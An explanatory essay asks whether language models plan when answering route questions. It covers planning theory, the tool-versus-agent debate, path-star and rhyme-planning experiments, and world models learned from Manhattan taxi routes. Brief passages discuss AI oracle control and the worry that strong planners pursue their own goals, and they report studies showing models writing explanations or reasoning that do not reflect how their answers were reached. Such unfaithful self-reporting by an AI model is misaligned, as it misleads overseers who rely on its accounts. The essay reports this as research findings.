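# Whether question answering by language models can amount to goal-directed planning

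## The route question and why it matters

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Chat assistants run on such programs, and a user can ask one for the quickest way from the station to the museum. Often the program returns a sensible list of turns. A navigation app returns much the same list by following a route-finding procedure that engineers wrote, and they can point to the lines of code that compare one road with another. No engineer wrote such a procedure into a language model, which produces directions with the same machinery it uses to write limericks and cover letters.

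The user's question is a *planning query*, a question whose correct answer is a *plan* for getting from a stated start to a stated goal. A plan is a sequence of actions, which may depend on what the traveller observes along the way. Directions are an everyday example, and instructions for unscrambling a Rubik's Cube have the same form.

People disagree about three questions here. The first is whether the model worked the route out or reproduced one that somebody had already written down. The second is whether producing the route is goal-directed behaviour, as a taxi driver's behaviour is when she heads for the museum. The third is how often such answers must be right before it makes sense to follow them. These questions are more independent than one might expect, since a tourist leaflet can provide a reliable route without doing any planning, and a lost driver who plans hard and very much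 wants to arrive can still end up in the wrong place.

The issue matters to people who worry about advanced AI because a system that only drew up excellent plans would be very useful, and a person could review each plan before anyone carried it out. If any system good enough at planning ends up pursuing its own goals, that safeguard is weaker than it looks. The issue also matters in practice because a person or a program may act on a model's answer.

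### A town with six streets

The example map is small enough to check by hand, with five corners (A, B, C, D and F) and six one-way streets.

| Street | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| A to B | 4 |
| A to C | 1 |
| C to B | 2 |
| C to D | 1 |
| B to F | 2 |
| D to F | 7 |

The user is at A and wants to reach F. There are only three routes. A-B-F takes 4 + 2 = 6 minutes, A-C-B-F takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and A-C-D-F takes 1 + 1 + 7 = 9. The quickest route uses more streets than A-B-F, so choosing the route with the fewest streets gives the wrong answer.

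Lavalle (2006), in *Discrete Planning*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard definition of a planning problem. It has five parts, all of them easy to find on the map:

- A set of states, X. A state is one distinct situation of the world. Here there are five: the driver is at A, at B, at C, at D or at F.
- For each state x, a set of available actions, U(x). At A the driver can take the street to B or the street to C. At B the only action is to drive to F.
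- A transition function, f, which gives the state that follows when the driver takes action u in state x. So f(A, drive to C) = C.
- A start, here A.
- A set of goal states, here just F.

Any sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal state solves what Lavalle calls the feasible planning problem, and all three routes do that. Preferring the five-minute route takes one more ingredient, a cost. Each action u in state x gets a number l(x, u), which on this map is the minutes the street takes. For a plan with K actions the total cost is

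L = l(x₁, u₁) + l(x₂, u₂) + … + l(x_K, u_K) + a final term,

where the final term is 0 if the plan ends at a goal state and infinite if it does not. Lavalle likens the running total to a taxi meter. For A-C-B-F it comes to 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5. The plan A-C-B, which stops one street short, uses up three minutes and costs infinity, which seems about right for someone who needed to be at F. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest L.

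To use this definition, someone has to decide what goes into a state. LaValle remarks that a problem about moving a robot around France should not track light bulbs in China, but it must track whatever affects the outcome. If the street from B to F jams at 8:30, then being at B at 8:20 and being at B at 8:40 are different states, and the five-state description no longer works. The definition also assumes that the transitions are fully known and predictable, but real streets can close unexpectedly.

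A planning problem also rarely comes with a full list of its states. Lavalle's Rubik's Cube has twelve possible turns in every state, and nobody lists all the positions before starting. Likewise, a user who asks for directions doesn't normally type in the streets. A navigation app has the streets in a database, while a language model has the user's question and whatever it learned in training. If it learned an internal representation of an environment's states and how actions change them, that representation is usually called a *world model*. It serves as X, U and f in Lavalle's notation.

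*Search* means comparing possible sequences of actions by their predicted results before choosing one. A driver who totals the routes at 6, 5 and 9 minutes and takes the shortest is searching. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for each situation, and it may or may not involve search. "At A go to C, at C go to B, at B go to F" is a policy, and a driver who has it on a card arrives in five minutes without comparing anything. It is hard to tell whether a model worked out its answer mostly because, as with these two drivers, both methods can produce the same behavior.

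### How a language model learns to answer

Training begins with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of existing text, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the Internet.

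The model produces an answer by repeating the same kind of prediction in a loop. Suppose the user has typed in the six streets and the text so far reads "From A, go first to". The model assigns some probability to B and some to C. The surrounding software selects a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The route therefore appears one corner at a time, and nothing in this outer loop compares whole routes. Comparison could still happen within each prediction, which is a large computation. Predicting the next corner in a correct set of directions well might well depend on something like looking ahead, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

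Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, more specialized body of text. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, the essayist Gwern (2019) took the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on Internet text, and trained it further on 117 megabytes of poetry from Project Gutenberg so that it would produce verse. Companies that build chat assistants fine-tune models on examples of questions and good answers. A model that might otherwise follow a question with more questions, as a web page might, then follows it with an answer.

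Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores instead of existing text. The model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. For the street map, the scorer could be a few lines of code that add up the minutes, so A-C-B-F scores higher than A-B-F, and a route along a street that does not exist gets no score. Nobody has to supply the right route in advance. After this training, the model may produce a route because routes like it arrived sooner, whereas after prediction training it may produce one because text in the training data followed the same pattern. This is one reason people use the word "goal" when they describe models trained with reinforcement learning, although a target in the training procedure does not automatically become a goal of the trained program.

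### From Google Maps to GPT-2 and after

Route-finding became a standard example in arguments about AI risk through Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on May 11, 2012. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of machines vastly more intelligent than people. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

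As Karnofsky understood it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings to get another, or ignore it. Google Maps was a better planner than Karnofsky, but he did not consider it an agent. He used the term *tool AI* for systems like this, which compute and display an answer and leave any action to the user. He thought that far more capable systems could work the same way, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

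An *oracle* is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to questions. LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines ways of controlling an oracle much more intelligent than a person. But a chat assistant connected only to the user's screen also fits the definition, since it returns only text when asked for the way from A to F. An oracle and a tool can look the same to the person asking. However, Karnofsky held that a tool has no motivations of any kind, while the definition of an oracle restricts only the system's outputs and leaves open what drives it.

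An *agent* chooses actions, observes their results and chooses again in pursuit of a goal. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his argument, gave the example of the robot that cleaned their living room. It moves, detects a chair leg, and moves differently.

Having a goal may not be enough to distinguish the robot from Google Maps. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's work, pointed out that Google Maps can also be described as having the goal of arranging the pixels on the screen so that they show the shortest route. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, to any set of actions. If "has a goal" applies that widely, we learn nothing about route answers in particular from the label.

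A more useful starting point is to call behaviour *goal-directed* when a goal explains it and when it changes as the goal, or the way to reach it, changes. We can test this on the map. If the destination changes to D, the answer should become A-C-D. If the destination is still F but the street from C to B is closed, the answer should become A-B-F, which is now the quickest route at six minutes. Google Maps would presumably pass this test, so the definition may look too generous. Stricter definitions exist.

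GPT-2 brought a new kind of system into the argument, one that nobody had built to find routes or plan anything. *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, a 2019 LessWrong post, described giving the small version of the model twenty answered questions of the form "Is a such-and-such good?", followed by one unanswered question. The model could not do the task. When given part of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to continue, the model kept up the poem's "Moloch in…" pattern. The author concluded that the pattern came from a copy of the poem in the training data, not from the lines in the prompt. A fluent answer to a route question might likewise come from the training data.

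Commenters on *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2* went on to discuss much stronger, then hypothetical, models. One argued that a system able to answer complicated technical questions must be using resources to further a goal of answering them. Another replied that by this reasoning a pocket calculator has the goal of doing arithmetic.

By 2026 the stronger models are in everyday use, and developers no longer use them only to answer questions. They connect a model to a *scaffold*, ordinary software that feeds the model's outputs into tools and returns the results to the model. Take the query about getting from A to F. In a chat window, the model outputs "A-C-B-F" and the exchange ends. In a scaffold, the same model might output a request to a traffic service, receive a report that the street from C to B is closed, and then output an instruction that sends a delivery van along A-B-F. The model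 has the same weights and outputs a string of tokens in both cases, but only the scaffolded setup fits the definition of an agent quite well. So "tool", "oracle" and "agent" now often describe ways of setting up a model, whereas in 2012 they described different things one might build.

The change also affects how good the answers have to be. If a chat assistant returns A-B-F when A-C-B-F was available, the user loses a minute and will probably never know. If it returns A-C-D-B-F, a user who gets as far as D will see that no street runs from there to B. If a van's scaffold passes on that route without checking it against the map, nobody is on board to notice the error, and the only street out of D takes seven minutes.

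## Recall, local rules and search as ways to produce a route

A language model that gives the route A-C-B-F may have repeated it from its training data, followed a rule for choosing each next street, or compared whole routes. A user can't tell which from the route alone. These processes can produce the same route on one map but different routes after a street closes.

### Three ways across town

*Recall* is the simplest way to produce a route. Suppose a web page in the training data advised drivers to go from A to F by way of C and B. A model that reproduces this advice outputs A-C-B-F, the best route, at five minutes. The model didn't need to compare the streets to do this, though whoever wrote the page may have compared them.

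A *local rule* picks the next street by looking only at the streets that leave the current corner. Take the rule "drive down the shortest street, and never turn back". At A, the street to C takes one minute and the street to B takes four, so the driver goes to C. From there, D is one minute away and B is two, so the driver goes to D, where the only street onward takes seven minutes. This route, A-C-D-F, takes nine minutes and is the slowest on the map. But the rule can also do well by luck. If the street from C to D took three minutes instead of one, the driver would go to B and complete A-C-B-F in five minutes. Nobody could then tell from the answer alone whether the driver had used the rule, recall or search.

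*Search* compares the totals of 6, 5 and 9 minutes and picks 5. It can also find the 5-minute route without listing every route, by working backward from F. B is 2 minutes from F and D is 7. From C, going through B takes 2 + 2 = 4 minutes and going through D takes 1 + 7 = 8, so the shortest time from C to F is 4 minutes. From A, going through B takes 4 + 2 = 6 minutes and going through C takes 1 + 4 = 5.

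Now close the street from C to B before the driver sets off.

| Process | All streets open | C to B closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | A-C-B-F, 5 minutes | A-C-B-F, impossible |
| Shortest next street | A-C-D-F, 9 minutes | A-C-D-F, 9 minutes |
| Search | A-C-B-F, 5 minutes | A-B-F, 6 minutes |

The local rule works better than recall after the closure only because it never used that street, so a route that still works after a closure is not much evidence of search. Even the best route is little evidence in a single case, since the training data might have included a page about the diversion. For similar reasons, researchers have tested models trained on Manhattan taxi routes with detours, and have renamed the objects in planning puzzles.

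The driver might also discover the closure only on reaching C. If the streets are one-way, the driver has to continue through D, which takes another eight minutes. If the street between A and C carried traffic both ways, at one minute in each direction, turning back and going through B would take only 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 minutes. A driver who never turns back would miss this faster route, and so would one who searched for a route only at A. Finding it requires *replanning*, which means making a new plan when the old one no longer fits the world.

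### The path-star task

Probability theory offers one argument that a program trained to predict the next token could learn to search. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce the output of any planner. Sceptics reply that small errors accumulate. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a more than 86% chance of containing an error.

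Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, thought that this exchange missed a more serious problem: training may never produce a good next-step predictor. A program wrapped around a model can check for errors and backtrack if the model usually predicts the right next step, but it doesn't help if the model never learned to do so. They designed the path-star task, a very easy route problem, to show that training can fail in this way.

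In Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, several roads lead out from a central corner, each running through a few more corners to its own dead end. The roads never meet again. The prompt lists all the streets in random order, followed by the start, which is always the centre, and the goal, which is the end of one road. The answer is the list of corners from start to goal. For example, a prompt with two roads might list 12→58, 7→31, 31→4 and 7→12, with start 7 and goal 58. The answer is 7, 12, 58. Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 examples and drew the corner numbers at random for each graph, so memorizing routes did not help.

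A person can solve this by working backwards from the goal. Only one street leads into 58, and it comes from 12, which can itself be reached only from 7. Reversing this list gives the route.

The models instead learned a shortcut, because of a standard feature of training called *teacher forcing*. When a model predicts a token during training, the text before it is the correct answer so far, even if the model would have produced something else. So when it has to predict 58, the text already contains "7, 12". Only one street leaves 12, so the model can get the right token by copying the street's far end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up involuntary cues from its trainer.

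The cheat fails only for the first corner after the centre, where the model must look ahead to choose between 12 and 31. The later corners no longer help the model learn to look ahead, since the cheat already predicts them. To get the first corner right, the model has to trace the entire road back from the goal, and a procedure with one faulty step scores no better than one in which every step is faulty. If each of 5 steps has 10 candidate operations, only one of the 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations works.

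The experiments matched this account's prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch, further trained an existing GPT-2 Large, and also tried Mamba, a different type of network. On new graphs of exactly the same shape as the training graphs, the models found the right road about as often as random guessing would (20% of the time with five roads). When given a randomly chosen first corner, the models nearly always followed that road to its end, wherever it led, except on graphs with many roads. Following the given road is a local rule, though a less sensible one than "take the shortest street".

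The same kinds of network could learn the task when trained to write the route backward, from goal to start. Another fix was to replace the preceding steps of the correct answer with blanks, which made the cheat impossible. This was too hard for the models on most graphs, but they learned the task on some of the easier ones, getting the nodes nearest the goal right first.

Next-token training may still be able to teach planning. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), by Arvid Frydenlund, tracks how the cheat forms during training and finds the same pattern, with accuracy on the first step stuck at chance. But Frydenlund also showed that models can learn the task with teacher forcing if the setup changes. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund traced the failure to excess supervision and gave several ways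 for an ordinary language model to solve the task. On this account, the task is hard because it is so minimal that a model can't learn it in smaller pieces.

Other researchers changed what the model has to predict. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict several tokens at once, and these models found routes in artificial graphs better than models trained on next-token prediction. They also proved that, on a star graph, this training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to attend to the goal first and then trace the route backward. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, and only training on the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn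 Compact World Models* (2025) trains the model to predict its own next internal state and reports close to 100% accuracy on every shape of path-star graph tested.

The gains are smaller on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), next-token training gave accuracies from 45.6% to 77.9%, depending on the size of the training set, and an elaborate two-token variant gave 52.8% to 85.7%.

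Success on the path-star task shows that the goal influenced the model's first step, which doesn't happen with the cheat. But the model could succeed without comparing alternatives. Going backward from the goal, there is only one street to follow at each step, so the local rule "take the street that leads here" is enough. On the town map, two streets lead into F and two lead into B, so finding the quickest way back from F requires adding up and comparing minutes, which the path-star task never does.

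### A rhyme chosen in advance

Chat models learn from far more than star graphs, so another approach is to look inside a chat model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a second network to describe the model's internal activity in terms of 30 million *features*, many of which are active when the text involves a recognizable concept. Researchers can turn a feature up or down and see whether the output changes.

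In one of the researchers' simpler cases, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Features for Texas were active along the way, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This suggests that the model identified the state and then its capital. The researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside this two-step process, so even a one-word answer may involve both recalling the answer and working it out.

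Lindsey and colleagues used rhyme to study planning in a language model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and pick the rhyme only at the end of the line.

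The researchers then suppressed "rabbit", and the model wrote a line suited to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at the line break, "green" became a likely ending. The same change had no effect at other positions. They also added "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

This is good evidence that the model sometimes settles on a word early and writes towards it, but it is less clear how often it does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

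Looking ahead slightly can also help in writing ordinary prose. In a LessWrong discussion of the study *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gave the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. Choosing "An" instead of "A" depends on which noun comes next.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this on Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. They required more than the ability to read a future word from the model's internal activity, since a program that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is very predictable but doesn't plan. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce both a later word (forward planning) and earlier words that suit that word (backward planning).

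Hanna and Ameisen found that only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose internals they examined, reliably produced "an" where needed in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Turning off the "accountant" features made the correct "an" less likely, and turning them up helped models that had got it wrong. They found much less evidence of planning in couplets. They could push the larger models towards a different rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the old line had, so the models had a target rhyme but did not build the line towards it.

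Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, were more positive about planning. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered a model from one rhyme to another by adding the average difference in internal activity between lines with the two endings. One model, steered towards "-ight", replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light". To check whether the models prepared for a rhyme, they took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steering answers to questions also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

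How much this shows depends on where the researchers intervened. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In many of them, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a line that called for a different rhyme. This redirected up to 63% of the rhymes in Gemma-3-27B, though they used only five pairs of prompts and the uncertainty range is 48% to 78%. It had almost no effect in any other model. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line worked in most models, which apparently refer back to "fright" when they need a rhyme for it. Maar and colleagues mostly steered at that word, which is not very different from editing the prompt. When they steered at the line break, the effect was pronounced in only two models, one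 of which was Gemma-3-27B.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found an even sharper effect in two smaller models. In one example, an intervention raised the probability of the word "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46%. But the intervention worked only at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, so its effect is hard to distinguish from choosing the next word. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin added that the line break has no causal effect in these models. So at least one open model shows a fairly close counterpart to Anthropic's result, and most of the others tested seem to produce rhymes without one.

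Even the clearest of these cases does not establish that the model searches. At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for two candidate words active at once, the closest the rhyme experiments come to a comparison. Search would also require the model to predict how the line would turn out with each word and use those predictions to choose. The experiments are equally consistent with the model simply using the more strongly associated word. When the researchers added "green" to a poem whose first line ended in "fall", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", despite the failed rhyme. This is only weak evidence against a comparison, since a strong enough intervention might override one.

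A route model could likewise represent F, or even B, while it produces "C", without representing 5, 6 or 9 minutes anywhere. To show search, an experimenter would want to find internal quantities that track the time of each route. Raising the quantity for A-C-B-F above six minutes should change the first turn from C to B. Nothing rules out this kind of search in neural networks in general. Ma and Rui cite earlier work that found learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may also encourage planning more than teacher forcing does, because in reinforcement learning the model has to continue from its own bad first step.

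### Search in written reasoning

Many chat assistants write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. For the town map, an assistant might list A-B-F at 6 minutes, A-C-B-F at 5 and A-C-D-F at 9, and then recommend A-C-B-F. The text contains the alternatives, their predicted results and the choice. The process as a whole is search, even though each line can be easy and the model may well recall that 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Maar and colleagues call planning *explicit* when the plan is part of the model's output and *implicit* when it exists only in hidden activity. The rhyme experiments concern implicit planning.

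Writing also gets around the difficulty in the path-star task. A model that can write "58, 12, 7" before answering only has to look up one street at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their results don't contradict studies in which chains of thought made multi-step problems learnable, because their own models had to produce the first corner and couldn't write the reversed path first.

Written search should count as the model's planning if the answer depends on the writing, just as a driver who adds up the minutes on an envelope is still planning. But the writing may instead be a plausible story about an answer the model reached another way. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked afterwards how it got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying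 the one. That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have influenced it. Reasoning written beforehand can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that led to it.

A model could do the same with a route, by recalling A-C-B-F and then writing three totals that happen to support it. An experimenter can test this by changing the written total for A-C-B-F from 5 to 8 and letting the model continue. If it recommends A-B-F, the answer depended on the written comparison. If it still recommends A-C-B-F, the answer may have come from elsewhere. But the model may also have added up the minutes again and corrected the total, so the experimenter has to read what it writes after the change.

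Whether the model has searched depends on whether it compares the routes itself. Suppose an ordinary program lists the routes, queries the model for the minutes on each street and picks the route with the lowest total. The combined system has searched, but the model has only supplied six travel times.

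## What models trained on Manhattan taxi routes learned

A chat model's training data may include directions for almost any well-known route, so it is hard to tell how the model produced an answer. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoided this problem by training models only on routes through Manhattan. Because they had every training route and a complete street map, they could request routes that weren't in the training data and then force the models to deviate from them. The models gave excellent directions, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of them had learned a coherent map of the city.

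Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internals of one of those models and found an accurate map. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the model sometimes loses track of its position on the map, and a different model gives the most direct routes.

### Three sets of routes

Vafa and colleagues started with records of Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014 and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a "street" runs from one intersection to the next. Each training text consists of a start, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE E", and an end marker. It doesn't include the intersections along the way. For the small town used earlier, a text would contain A and F, followed by three directions. A model would have to learn from many such texts that the first direction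 leads from A to C.

They built three training sets:

- Shortest paths. For each taxi ride, ordinary route-finding software computed the shortest route from pickup to dropoff, which gave 2.9 million routes.
- Noisy shortest paths. The software did the same on 50 versions of the map, each with random delays that imitated traffic. This gave 31 million routes.
- Random walks. The software started at a random intersection and took random streets for up to 100 moves, and the place where it stopped became the destination. This gave 91 million routes.

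Vafa and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on each set. The shortest-path model they analysed has 89 million weights, and the other two have 1.5 billion each. All three gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for start and destination pairs that were not in the training data. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

### Testing for a map from outside

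For all three models, nearly 100% of moves followed a street that exists, but Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show that such a high score can reveal little about what a model has learned. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room left is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

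They therefore compared longer continuations. Their *compression* test takes two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is valid after one is also valid after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the small town, A-B and A-C-B both reach B, and the only street onward leads to F. A model that accepts this street after A-B but rejects it after A-C-B has not captured the fact that both routes lead to the same place.

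The *distinction* test uses routes that end in different places. If a driver can go to D from C but not from B, a model with a good map should accept "go to D" only at C.

A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A model fails the compression test on a pair if even one of 30 sampled continuations is a mismatch. The shortest-path model passed for 10% of pairs, the noisy model for 5% and the random-walk model for 50%. In the distinction test, the random-walk model detected essentially all the real differences between places, while the shortest-path model detected 20% and the noisy model 24%.

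Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's answers implied. They requested routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their drawing program used real streets where it could, and when a route took a street that doesn't exist, it added the false street that let the route continue longest. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain these streets, they put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much closer to the real Manhattan.

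The detour test is closest to what a driver would care about. At each move, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. All streets stayed open, and the destination could always be reached. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
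| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the model completed 69% of rides (the standard error is five percentage points). Shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves, so roughly 0.99³⁸ = 68% of rides would have no detour. This suggests that the model failed on nearly every ride where a detour occurred.

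The random-walk model also did worse when the researchers forced it to take the legal move it ranked lowest. When they replaced 75% of moves this way, it completed 51% of rides.

Models that play the board game Othello show the same split. Vafa and colleagues tested one model trained on championship games and another trained on synthetic games. When they replaced 10% of moves at random, the championship-game model completed 5% of games legally, while the synthetic-game model completed 97%. Good players seldom make terrible moves, so the championship games contained few examples of how to play after one.

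### A map inside the random-walk model

Vafa and colleagues had already found that a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from the random-walk model's internal activity with 99% accuracy, which suggested that the model kept track of its location. To test whether the model used this information, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activity, as in the rhyme experiments, and checked whether the model's moves changed.

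The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left a characteristic pattern for each place. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the model's current activity. This method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

The editing test used pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. For example, if the destination F is north of B and east of D in the small town, a taxi at B should go north. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the pattern for "B" and added the pattern for "D", without changing the text of the route. If the model uses these patterns to locate the taxi, it should now send the taxi east.

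In 200 test scenes, the model made the move that suited the false position 93% of the time. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections. In a much larger set of scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

The model has also learned the streets. The pattern for an intersection is enough to recover the exact set of legal moves there in 99.4% of cases. When the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and then gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. In LaValle's notation, the model has learned the states X, the actions U and much of the transition function f.

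This is strong evidence for a world model in the sense used here. The editing test matters most because it shows that the model uses its map to choose moves. The model also updates a running estimate of its position rather than recomputing it from the full list of directions at each step. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the record of past positions cut the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, and keeping just the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%.

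### The goal compass

To choose among legal streets, the random-walk model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a pattern of internal activity that encodes the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. They found it by sorting moments from many rides into 16 groups by bearing and comparing the average activity in each group. On new rides, the bearing they read from the compass had a median error of 18.1°.

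When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing at each move, the model drove roughly that way for the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1°. Having to follow the streets wasn't the main reason for the error, since the best legal route of 12 moves had a median error of only 1°.

Removing the compass had a very different effect from damaging the map. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Removing an equally large random part of the model's activity made no difference.

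Even with a working compass, the model takes indirect routes, because its training routes wandered and often passed through the destination before returning to it later. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, the routes that ended at the destination averaged 3.72 times the shortest possible length. Beckmann and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on rides that stopped at the destination with its activity on rides that passed through and kept going. From the difference they derived a single adjustable pattern, the *commit-to-goal feature*. Turning it towards commitment cut the average length to 1.26 times the shortest, but the share of rides ending at the destination also fell, from 94.7% to 88.6%. Turning it the other way made the routes even longer, and only 41.7% of rides ended at the destination.

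I would not read too much into the name, since "commit" here describes an effect on routes and stopping.

### Losing its place

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the model sometimes losing track of its location and then using a correct map from the wrong place.

The model has to fit patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into an activity space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation between the patterns lies in 244 dimensions. The patterns therefore overlap. Usually the pattern for the true position dominates. When it weakens and background noise grows, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model outputs a move that would be legal there.

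Mistaking one intersection for another often does no harm. In the small town, B and D each have one way out, to F, so a model that names the next corner could mistake B for D and still give a legal move. Mistaking B for C is riskier, because the model might then say "go to D", which is impossible from B. The random-walk model tends to give similar patterns to intersections with the same legal moves, so its most likely mix-ups are harmless. The model can then recover using its record of recent positions.

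The serious errors come mostly on long rides. The random pairs used to draw the map were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training routes, and a model that wanders can still be far from its destination after 60 moves. Moments when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of these test rides, but 57.4% of the failures in which the taxi left the real streets. Repeated detours had a similar effect because they left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, though a single forced move did little to the model's record of its position.

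Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the pattern for the true position after every move:

| Test of the random-walk model | Unedited | With position strengthened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

(Their rerun of the adversarial detours gave a higher starting figure than the 51% in the original paper.)

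The edit removed about two-thirds of the failures on long rides, which is good support for the explanation that the model loses track of its position. It removed only about a quarter of the failures on detours. A better edit might remove more, and some of the detour rides failed because the model stopped in the wrong place without ever making an illegal move. Still, lost position has not been shown to explain all the failures after a detour.

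The case against the compression test is stronger. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the model had the correct position at the end of both routes in all of them, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So a low score here mostly reflects how hard the rest of the ride is, and is little evidence of whether the model recognised that two routes had met.

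Vafa and colleagues put random errors into correct routes and showed that isolated errors don't produce such a strange map. But a model's errors aren't isolated once it has lost track of its position, because it may continue the route as if from somewhere else. The drawing program would then have to invent streets to fit.

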